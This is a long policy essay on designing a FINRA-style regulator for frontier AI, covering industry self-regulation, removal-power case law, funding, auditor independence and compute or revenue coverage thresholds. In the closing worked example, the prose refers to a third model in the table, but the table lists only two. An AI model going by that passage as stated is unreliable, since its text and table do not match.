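Thomas has published the most detailed plan for an AI version of FINRA, and he changed important parts of it between April and July 2026. In April he wanted to build on the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association of leading developers. Each member company would have had a board seat and helped pay for the body directly.

In July he proposed that member companies elect a limited number of industry governors instead. He argues that an elected governor is less able to push through rules that favour one firm, and that a seat for every company would make the board too large. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A candidate would need majority support from both groups, and the supervising agency could veto the result. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

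Board elections would make less difference in AI than in stockbroking. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen member companies, so if its board had ten industry seats, as FINRA's does, almost every company could have one. Elections would give the companies a real choice only if the board were much smaller.

Thomas would split CAISI to create the supervising agency. The parts that test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. The new agency would approve the industry body's rules and budget, hear appeals, and punish the body if it neglected its duties. The agency would also decide which companies had to join, because existing members would have an interest in setting that requirement to suit themselves.

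Thomas would combine two existing powers to deal with an industry body that writes a few easy rules and then stops. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard on a particular subject, but has no good remedy if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete them. Under Thomas's plan, the supervising agency could request a rule by a legal deadline and write its own if the industry body failed to produce an adequate one. Developers would have a reason to act, since they would rather draft the rule themselves. To stop the agency from taking over all the drafting, he would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, require it to give reasons and allow developers to sue.

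A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing. The levy would cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American computers. It would also make the body less dependent on any one developer, although this benefit is limited because Google is both a developer and one of the largest providers of computing power.

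For most violations, the industry body would examine the company and seek a settlement that fixed the problem. It could impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring. The supervising agency would focus on major violations that called for large fines or the suspension of a model. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the industry body to sign off on evaluations. If employers could not take that licence away, officers might find it easier to refuse to sign off.

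### Could Congress give an agency the same advantages?

Thomas begins his case for an industry body with four problems. Competition pushes developers to cut safety work, outsiders know less about the models than the companies do, the technology changes faster than the law, and the worst harms would be irreversible. Competition and irreversible harms are reasons for binding rules before release, but they do not show that a private body should write the rules. A government rule would also bind all developers at once, without requiring an antitrust exemption. The argument for a private body therefore depends on speed, pay and expertise.

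FINRA's quicker track for minor rules is an advantage when a test can become obsolete within months. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version, which can take years. In April Thomas wanted the AI body to update its tests immediately, and the agency could suspend a change afterwards. By July he was saying that the Constitution requires the supervising agency to approve every new rule. On that view, the fast track would be lawful only if courts accepted that a new test under an existing rule is not a new rule. Congress could also let a government agency update its tests without a full rulemaking each time, so speed alone doesn't require a private body.

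Thomas's best argument is about pay. He expects good AI engineers to cost $1 million a year, and Congress does not allow civil servants to earn anything close to that. But two financial regulators are partial counterexamples to his claim that Congress never gives an ordinary agency such freedoms. The OCC relies on fees from banks instead of an annual appropriation, and both it and the SEC can pay more than the ordinary federal scale. Neither pays $1 million, but they show that Congress will relax the usual rules for an agency when it thinks the work requires it.

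The government would still need highly paid engineers if a private body wrote the rules. The supervising agency would have to understand those rules well enough to approve or rewrite them, and in Thomas's plan it also keeps CAISI's job of testing models before release. Its supervision would be weak unless it could hire people able to do this work, but hiring them would make the industry body less necessary.

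Expertise depends partly on pay and partly on what people have seen inside the companies. Thomas proposes that developers lend staff to the committees that draft rules. A government agency could put the same people on an advisory committee, or use legal powers to demand the information from the companies. The companies might share more with a body they helped to run, but they would also have more opportunity to shape its rules in their favour.

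The remaining argument for an industry body is Thomas's political judgement that Congress will create one more readily than an agency with the same freedoms. But his plan also needs a new law, with a levy, compulsory membership and an antitrust exemption. A Congress willing to pass that law might also authorise higher agency salaries. If it would not, a private body would be the more realistic way to hire the engineers.

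### Secrets, and several small bodies instead of one

An AI regulator would have to protect a kind of information that FINRA does not handle. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. An AI regulator might discover, for example, how to make a model carry out a serious cyberattack. Its early access to every leading company's models would also make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Google's suggestion of security clearances would help, but the regulator would need protection closer to an intelligence agency's than to FINRA's.

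*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) uses the history of finance to argue that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) focuses more on the risk that public oversight will slowly absorb the industry body. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, described the government's power over the stock exchanges as a shotgun behind the door, which he hoped never to use. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the industry bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions. Frazier expects the same to happen to an AI body, with required approvals and appeals accumulating until it is as slow as the agencies it was meant to improve on.

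He would have Congress charter several smaller private bodies, each under an existing agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models the system covered and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. The private bodies would develop tests and carry out audits. An agency would either make any decision to punish a company or suspend a model itself, or promptly review the decision before it took effect.

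The plan suits a model built for one purpose, but a frontier model can raise cyber and biological risks at the same time, so its developer would have to deal with several private bodies and several agencies. No existing department is clearly responsible for a danger such as loss of human control over a model. Frazier would give CAISI the questions that do not fit one field, so it could end up handling some of the gravest risks. Congress could still apply his division between private testing and public punishment to a single body.

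### The constitutional objection

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency supervises that body and keeps the final say. FINRA's defenders say the SEC does this. In its challenge to FINRA, Alpine argued that Congress has given FINRA too much power if it is private, and that if it is part of the government, its officials should be appointed under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which they are not.

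In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted part of the argument. It found that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine through the faster procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business with no government check. The court did not decide the wider questions. As Quinn Emanuel notes, the judges stressed that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine. This suggests that FINRA might find it harder to defend a case in which it enforced federal law. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews such expulsions before they take effect.

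The broader claims went back to a trial court. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed them, ruling for FINRA on seven of the eight counts. She held that FINRA is a private organisation, that its staff are therefore not government officers, and that it remains subordinate to the SEC. The eighth claim was that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury trial. Howell said Alpine would have to bring it directly in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

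Other cases raise the same issues. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld FINRA's lifetime ban on Eric Smith, a brokerage owner, because he had not raised his constitutional arguments before the SEC. The majority added that he might have been entitled to a jury if he had. On 1 April two FINRA member firms and their chief executive sued in Delaware, combining most of the constitutional theories in one case.

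In July, the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, filed a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026) asking the D.C. Circuit to void penalties because neither the president nor any other constitutional officeholder had appointed FINRA's hearing officers. One of the foundation's lawyers, Morgan (2026), extended the argument to AI the next month in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. He argues that people who wield real executive power must be appointed in the way the Constitution prescribes, and that FINRA's officials write rules, examine firms and enforce federal law without such appointments. He concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI regulator built in the same way would be too.

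The weak point in this argument is the claim that FINRA itself wields executive power. Howell found that the SEC holds the power and that FINRA takes only the first steps. Morgan can answer that the first steps are themselves harmful. The Delaware plaintiffs say they lost business and had personal brokerage accounts closed within days of FINRA's public complaint, before any hearing. A developer accused of releasing a dangerous model could suffer similar harm.

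Thomas answers the private nondelegation objection well, because in his plan the agency approves every rule, can enforce the rules itself, and hears appeals before a company goes to court. He does not answer the Appointments Clause argument, and parts of his design make it harder to answer. In the first round of the Alpine case, Judge Justin Walker of the D.C. Circuit objected that no government authority appoints FINRA's hearing officers and that the SEC has too little power to remove them. Thomas would bar the government from choosing or dismissing most of the board, to keep it independent of the president. Giving the agency those powers might satisfy Walker, but it would also bring the board under the president's control.

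An AI body might also find it harder than FINRA to persuade a court that it is private. Howell noted that FINRA grew out of an association that stockbrokers set up in 1939 without government intervention. Congress would create the AI body for a public purpose, and under one of Thomas's options the statute would name its first independent governors.

Legally, the safest arrangement would have the private body test models, investigate problems and recommend action, while a government agency issued any order with serious consequences. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy proposes something close to this in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). He would start with a voluntary scheme and make any compulsory one expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The agency's review of a stop order would have to be fast, because a dangerous model could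 spread during a long review and a harmless one could lose months of sales. Frazier suggests fixed deadlines, and rules set in advance on whether the developer may offer the model under extra safeguards during an appeal.

### New York's office in a financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act places the state's frontier AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that the office would assess large frontier developers and issue annual reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

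State employees will do the work under a superintendent appointed by the governor, so the objections to FINRA's private power do not apply. The president cannot dismiss them either. The department has experience of examining large companies that are reluctant to share their records, and it already charges financial firms for the cost of supervising them. But it has the same shortage of AI expertise that Thomas sees in the SEC, and a state has even less access than a federal financial regulator to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. The act does not require developers to get the office's approval before releasing a model. The act's future also depends on Congress, where some of the pending bills would override state laws on AI development.

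## Independence from the president and from the regulated companies

An "independent" regulator may be one that the president cannot control or one that its industry cannot. A law that secures the first kind of independence can weaken the second by preventing elected officials from dismissing the regulator's leaders for going easy on the companies. According to an essay in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the fear in banking was that the government would be too deferential to the banks, not too hostile. But if the president can dismiss the regulator's leaders at any time, a company that has won over the president has little need to win over the regulator.

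### How Congress used to protect a commission

For most of the past century, Congress gave commissioners fixed, staggered terms, so a new president inherited some commissioners chosen by the previous one. It usually let the president dismiss a commissioner only for a cause named in the law, such as neglect of duty, and not over policy. It also gave a few agencies funding outside the annual budget.

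These protections depend on each other. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve under a formula, so that its funding would not depend on an annual budget vote. This worked only while both Congress and the bureau's director supported it. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. That summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

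### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) prevents Congress from protecting most new regulators against dismissal. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five members served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in ...". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of these faults, but told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court upheld the same restriction for the same commission.

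On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the restriction by six votes to three and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that the people who help exercise it must answer to the president. He argued that they would not truly do so if the president could not remove them. In 1935 the Court had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected both labels and held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules with the force of law, investigates companies, decides cases against them and sues for penalties in federal court.

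An AI commission with real authority would likewise write binding testing requirements, decide whether a developer had met them, and order a model off the market if necessary. Under *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss a commissioner, without giving a reason, for blocking a favoured company's model or for refusing to block a rival's.

Roberts presented the result as a gain in accountability, since voters know whom to blame when one president is in charge. He added that a commission independent of the president is still subject to politics, because its members then tend to defer more to Congress. The accountability argument has some force for AI, where a handful of unelected commissioners might decide which models the whole country could use. But an election every four years is a weak check on decisions that officials make within weeks, and even weaker when the president cannot run again.

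Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the decision but worried about its effects. Congress gave independent agencies wide powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought the president would not control them, but now the president does. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution under a third. The government has already put improvised pressure on frontier developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then pressed OpenAI in a similar way. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to Thomas.

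### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which he first raised in a social media post telling her to resign. By five votes to four, the Court held that before removing a governor, the president must explain the evidence and give the governor a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Cook kept her seat while the case continued. The Court did not decide whether Trump had a good enough reason to remove her.

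The majority justified the exception on the grounds that early Congresses had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States out of the president's control and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the *Slaughter* rule. Courts may look for similar precedents from the founding era when other agencies claim an exception, and an AI regulator would struggle to find such a precedent.

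The Federal Reserve has experienced examiners and its own income, but a footnote in *Cook* makes it a poor place to put the AI regulator. The Court said that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy, which would include testing AI models.

The arrangement could also harm the central bank. A recent executive order put the Federal Reserve's regulatory work under presidential oversight but left monetary policy alone. Tarullo (2025), a former Federal Reserve governor, argued that this split was unworkable, because a president who could remove governors over regulation would also threaten their independence on interest rates. Disputes over AI releases would give a president more occasions to try to remove governors.

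### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools that the decision appears to leave intact. The Senate can still refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can require a minimum number of members for a commission to act, so that a president cannot fire most of them and have the rest make decisions. It can also require more than a simple majority for some decisions, which on a commission balanced between the parties would mean at least one vote from the minority party.

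These tools are better at preventing action than at causing it. If the law required approval before release, a supermajority rule could stop a president's allies from approving a dangerous model. If the law let developers release models unless the commission objected, the same rule would make it harder to stop one. The incoming Democratic majority in the Senate could refuse to confirm commissioners it distrusted, but an empty commission could not issue orders. Party balance may not last. Litigants may next challenge fixed terms and limits on how many members may come from one party, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026).

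The opinion in *Slaughter* also leaves room for bodies that do not exercise executive power. Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and the Supreme Court distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to create an office, whose staff the president could not fire, to test frontier models and report the results to legislators. An ordinary agency would keep the power to issue orders, and the president could ignore the office's reports. The office would still need access to the models, and if it could punish a developer for refusing, a court might well consider that executive power.

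### Thomas's private board

Thomas accepts that any supervising agency will now follow the party in power. For independence, he relies on the governing board of his proposed industry body, which he describes as "beyond presidential removal power". This is formally correct, since only the board could dismiss its members. But the president could replace the head of the supervising agency, and the new head could do much of what the president wanted by using the agency's powers over the body's appointments, budget, rules and appeals. A guaranteed minimum levy would provide income, but the body would still need the agency's approval to spend it.

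The board would make interference slower and easier to see. The governors would serve long, staggered terms, so a president could not replace them all within four years by waiting for their terms to end. Developers could challenge in court any rules the agency imposed. The board could keep testing models and, if the law let it publish, report results that embarrassed the White House. It could not keep a dangerous model off the market if the agency wanted the model released.

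A stronger board would be more exposed to the constitutional objection that a government agency must have the final say. Making the board private would not necessarily avoid that objection. Congress set up the PCAOB, which regulates auditors, as a private nonprofit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down their protection against removal by the SEC. In June 2021, less than five months after a change of president, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke.

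The government would not appoint most members of Thomas's board, so the board has a stronger claim than the PCAOB to be private. Courts may still have to decide how much of that claim to accept. A law-firm note in the National Law Review predicts litigation over agencies that claim a "quasi-private status". Thomas's plan would give the president less direct control than a commission would, but whoever controlled the supervising agency would still make the final decisions.

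### Gadinis's standards board

Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, would stop federal officials from writing standards altogether. He thinks frontier developers already have most of the necessary procedures and resources, including published safety frameworks and outside testers. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But developers cannot themselves supply a common written standard or independent auditors to check that each company has followed it. He wants to copy the way accounting solved this problem.

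In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. Gadinis calls it a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers separated standard-setting from the industry that paid for it. Members of the new board worked full time, cut their ties to firms, and received their pay from a separate foundation. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained only the right to veto new members. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The United States instead relies on its own Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which has a similar design.

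A president would find it hard to remove the members of such a board, since regulators can block a candidate but have no general power to dismiss a sitting member over a standard. It is easier to overrule the board. In 1994 the US Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against FASB's plan to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense. FASB retreated, asking companies only to disclose the cost, and did not require them to expense it until 2004. In October 2008, under pressure from the European Commission, the international board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets, which spared them from reporting losses.

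In both cases, companies that disliked a standard found politicians to press their case, so weak independence from politics also gave the industry influence over the rules. This did not require removing any member of either board.

Gadinis's history also shows how much a private board depends on government. The accounting club reformed only after the SEC threatened to withhold recognition, and companies obey accounting standards because securities regulators can punish those that do not. An AI standards board without such an enforcer could not stop a release. If a federal agency enforced the board's standards, the president could tell it to stop. The board's main advantage would be that states and foreign governments could adopt its standards too, and a president could not undo those decisions by firing federal officials.

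### When companies choose and pay their auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence from industry comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluting plants there had to commission a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half the plants under the old system. For the other half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers back to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

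Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

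The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment method and how much from the repeat measurements. It does show that legally required audits can produce almost worthless reports if the audited company hires the auditor. An AI law that let each developer pick its own evaluator would have the same flaw.

Random assignment would be harder in AI, because few organisations can test a frontier model well. Repeat checks would also be harder, because two competent teams may get different results from testing the same model, whereas an engineer can return to a chimney and take the same measurement. A regulator could still rerun a sample of each evaluator's tests and drop evaluators who repeatedly missed serious problems.

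### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this gap as a natural experiment and compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's on average. After it began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

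Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, but evidence from before the 2008 financial crisis suggests that some were. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds that banks divide into slices and sell. A leading rating agency often made favourable adjustments that its own main model did not support. By the agency's standards, the slices it rated AAA, the top rating, should on average have been rated BBB, eight steps lower. The deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Griffin and Tang could not observe the agency's motives, but one would expect this pattern if the agency wanted to keep its customers.

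In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call issuer-paid ratings the closest analogy to AI companies' funding of their own evaluators. The analogy fits a compulsory levy less well than a market in which developers shop for a lenient tester, because a company that must pay the same regulator whatever the regulator decides cannot take its business elsewhere.

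### Staff who later join the industry

Evidence from the SEC does not simply support the common suspicion that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers hoping for a private job might have gone easy on defendants to make friends, or been tougher to show future employers how good they were.

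On average, the evidence favoured the second explanation. The researchers judged toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms tended to get stronger results on these measures. The researchers did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. They also could not assign cases at random, so better lawyers may have both won more and received better job offers.

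The finding may not carry over to AI. Many law firms defend companies against the SEC, and they gain from hiring someone who knows how to win. An AI examiner would have perhaps a dozen similar potential employers, and would be examining all of them. A developer might still want the examiner who found the worst flaws in its model, but it might prefer the one who was easiest to work with.

The usual remedy is a waiting period before officials can join companies they have overseen. A long wait would deter recruits, since an AI engineer who gives up $1 million a year to work for the government might have to go without it for another year or two after leaving. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest combining conflict-of-interest rules with scholarships and stable careers for evaluators, so that fewer of them plan to leave. Thomas's idea of borrowing staff from developers to help draft rules would work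 against this, because those people would expect to go back.

### Appropriations, fees and fines

A regulator that depends on yearly appropriations has to satisfy the relevant congressional committees. This gives some influence over the regulator to voters and to any company that lobbies those committees. Funding the regulator through fees does not remove this problem if Congress still decides how much of the fee revenue the agency may spend, as it does with the SEC.

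Fees that go straight to the regulator protect it from budget fights but can make it depend on its largest payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank supervisor, got 12 to 15% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual, according to a 2011 Senate investigation. Banks could also change supervisors by changing their legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. An AI regulator with a dozen large payers would be even more exposed if any of them could leave or negotiate.

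A fixed formula solves part of this problem, because the regulator gains nothing by pleasing one company. But Thomas would tie his levy to spending on computing power, so the regulator's income would grow with the industry and fall if it persuaded developers to train fewer models. Congress could weaken the incentive to favor growth by fixing the regulator's budget for several years and adjusting the levy's rate to match.

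Letting a regulator keep its fines rewards it for finding violations, especially lucrative ones that are easy to prove, but not for preventing them. Baicker and Jacobson (2007), in *Finders Keepers*, found that American police made more drug arrests when they could keep more of the property they seized. Income from fines is also unpredictable, and a regulator that depended on it would run out of money if every company obeyed the law. Congress avoided giving the PCAOB an incentive to seek fines by directing its penalties to scholarships for accounting students. An AI law could direct fines to training evaluators.

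### Keeping industry money out of the standards

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the work of an AI oversight body into three separately funded parts. A body that takes no industry money would write the standards for what counts as safe and adequately tested. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops AI benchmarks. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Companies would also have to commit money and model access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

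The obvious objection is cost. At Thomas's figure of $1 million each, a hundred engineers would cost $100 million a year before computing costs. Frontier developers could easily afford that, since it is about 0.1 per cent of what investors paid for Anthropic's shares in November. A legislature or a charity would find it much harder. But under the proposal, the companies would bear much of the expense, which is for the shared tools, and a small group could write the standards for far less.

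A more serious difficulty is that whoever builds the tools also helps to set the standard. A written rule might require a test of whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, but the software determines which attacks the model has to attempt and what counts as success. Developers that paid for the software could favour tests their models were likely to pass. The standards body would therefore need enough engineers to inspect and change the tools, and paying them would bring back some of the cost.

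Money with no connection to the industry is also hard to find. Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round. The proposal's strict test, that no dollar from an AI company may influence the standards, is based on the source of the money, but the power to withhold it or attach conditions matters more. A levy that every developer must pay by law is industry money, but no developer can threaten to stop paying because it dislikes a standard.

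Congress could fund the standard-writers through a levy and set their budget for several years at a time. To limit the president's influence, the law could have the budget take effect automatically unless the supervising agency objected by a deadline and gave reasons a court could review.

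## Which developers and models the regulator would cover

The law that creates an AI regulator has to specify who must obey it. It can impose duties on anyone who develops a certain kind of model, or on developers above a certain size in all their work. Several American texts combine the two approaches, starting with models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to write into a statute, but capable models can be trained with fewer operations.

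### How finance decides whom to regulate

A company that sells new shares to the public registers the offering, and its duties under the Securities Act depend on what it is selling. A brokerage firm registers as a firm, and the SEC and FINRA oversee its staff, records and finances regardless of which shares it trades.

Regulators can also choose firms one by one, which lets them cover a firm that no general rule describes. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury secretary. The council can designate an insurer or investment company as systemically important if its failure could threaten the whole financial system, and the Federal Reserve then supervises that company. The council designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, and MetLife sued. In 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation, partly because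 the council had not considered the cost to the company.

### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. They compared banks with drug companies. Regulators watch the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The FDA can approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought frontier AI was closer to banking, because developers keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

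Some dangers do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or a developer might quietly drop an internal safety check. Hundreds of small models working together might do as much damage as one large model, even though each is below the regulatory threshold. A highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological data could also work with a weaker model that has it.

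Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, and no statute can easily specify which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that each large developer report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any system it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous.

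As an illustration, they drafted a rule covering any company that had spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but they argued that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that this would be obvious with only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

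They had less to say about dangerous models from small developers. If cheap models became able to help make a biological weapon, a company could release such a model after spending far less than $1 billion. They thought large developers would still need special rules, but admitted that for everyone else "we do not have any very good answer". This is a serious gap, because the dangers that best justify a regulator depend on what a model can do, not on its developer's budget. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, concluded that for now, computation thresholds combined with other measures were preferable to developer-based thresholds.

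### Computation, money, capability and designation

Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered a compromise, in which training one large model would bring the whole company under the regulator. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, works roughly in this way. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, each of them a simple sum such as an addition or multiplication. (The printed bill has "10✖26", which read literally would be 260 operations.) Heavier duties depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates:

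- A *large* frontier developer has had revenue of more than $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large* frontier developer has had revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

A large developer would have to register with the Commerce Department and name its main owners before developing or operating a frontier model. This is more like registering as a broker than registering a share offering, because the company files about itself and renews every year. The details may change, as Obernolte's co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

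California and New York also set thresholds for both computation and money, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. Their threshold for a large developer is $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that spends $1 billion but has little revenue could therefore count as large under the federal bill but not under the state laws.

Computation became the usual starting point because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says that while progress came mainly from larger training runs, regulators could track the chips and electricity those runs needed and roughly predict what the next model could do. Even then, computation was an indirect measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommended using a threshold only as a filter for choosing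 which models to examine more closely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators also depend on developers to report their own figures.

Revenue is easier to audit, and a revenue threshold spares start-ups. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups, prefers it to a threshold based on training costs, partly because several companies may train a model in turn and each knows only its own costs. But a revenue threshold could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model and cover a large one that earns billions from harmless models.

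A capability test would measure what the regulator cares about. Google would use a threshold of 10^26 operations only until officials had a standard based on whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making weapons of mass destruction. The Senate negotiators' draft would also apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, according to Stan, but the negotiators have not published a definition.

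Some definitions compare models with one another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Such a definition stays current without amendment. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous two years later, when it no longer counts as frontier AI because better models exist.

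Ball and Ramakrishnan also warned that if a dangerous result on a capability test brings a company under the regulator, the company has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. The law could avoid this by requiring a short set of standard tests for every model above a fairly low computing threshold, and reserving the heavier duties for models with worrying results.

Designation lets a regulator cover companies or models that a general rule misses. Thomas would let the supervising agency add companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid the rules. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power to designate a model on evidence such as benchmark results or the number of business users, even if the developer used less computation than the Act's threshold.

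### A worked example

Engineers estimate training computation with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on the same text, the total is about 1.2 × 10^26.

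The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, and this brings extra duties. The presumption covers both models, but a threshold of 10^26 covers only the larger one. The third model in the table also has a trillion parameters, but it uses only 50 billion of them for any one token, which is a common way to save computation. The formula counts only those 50 billion.

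| Model, trained on 20 trillion tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
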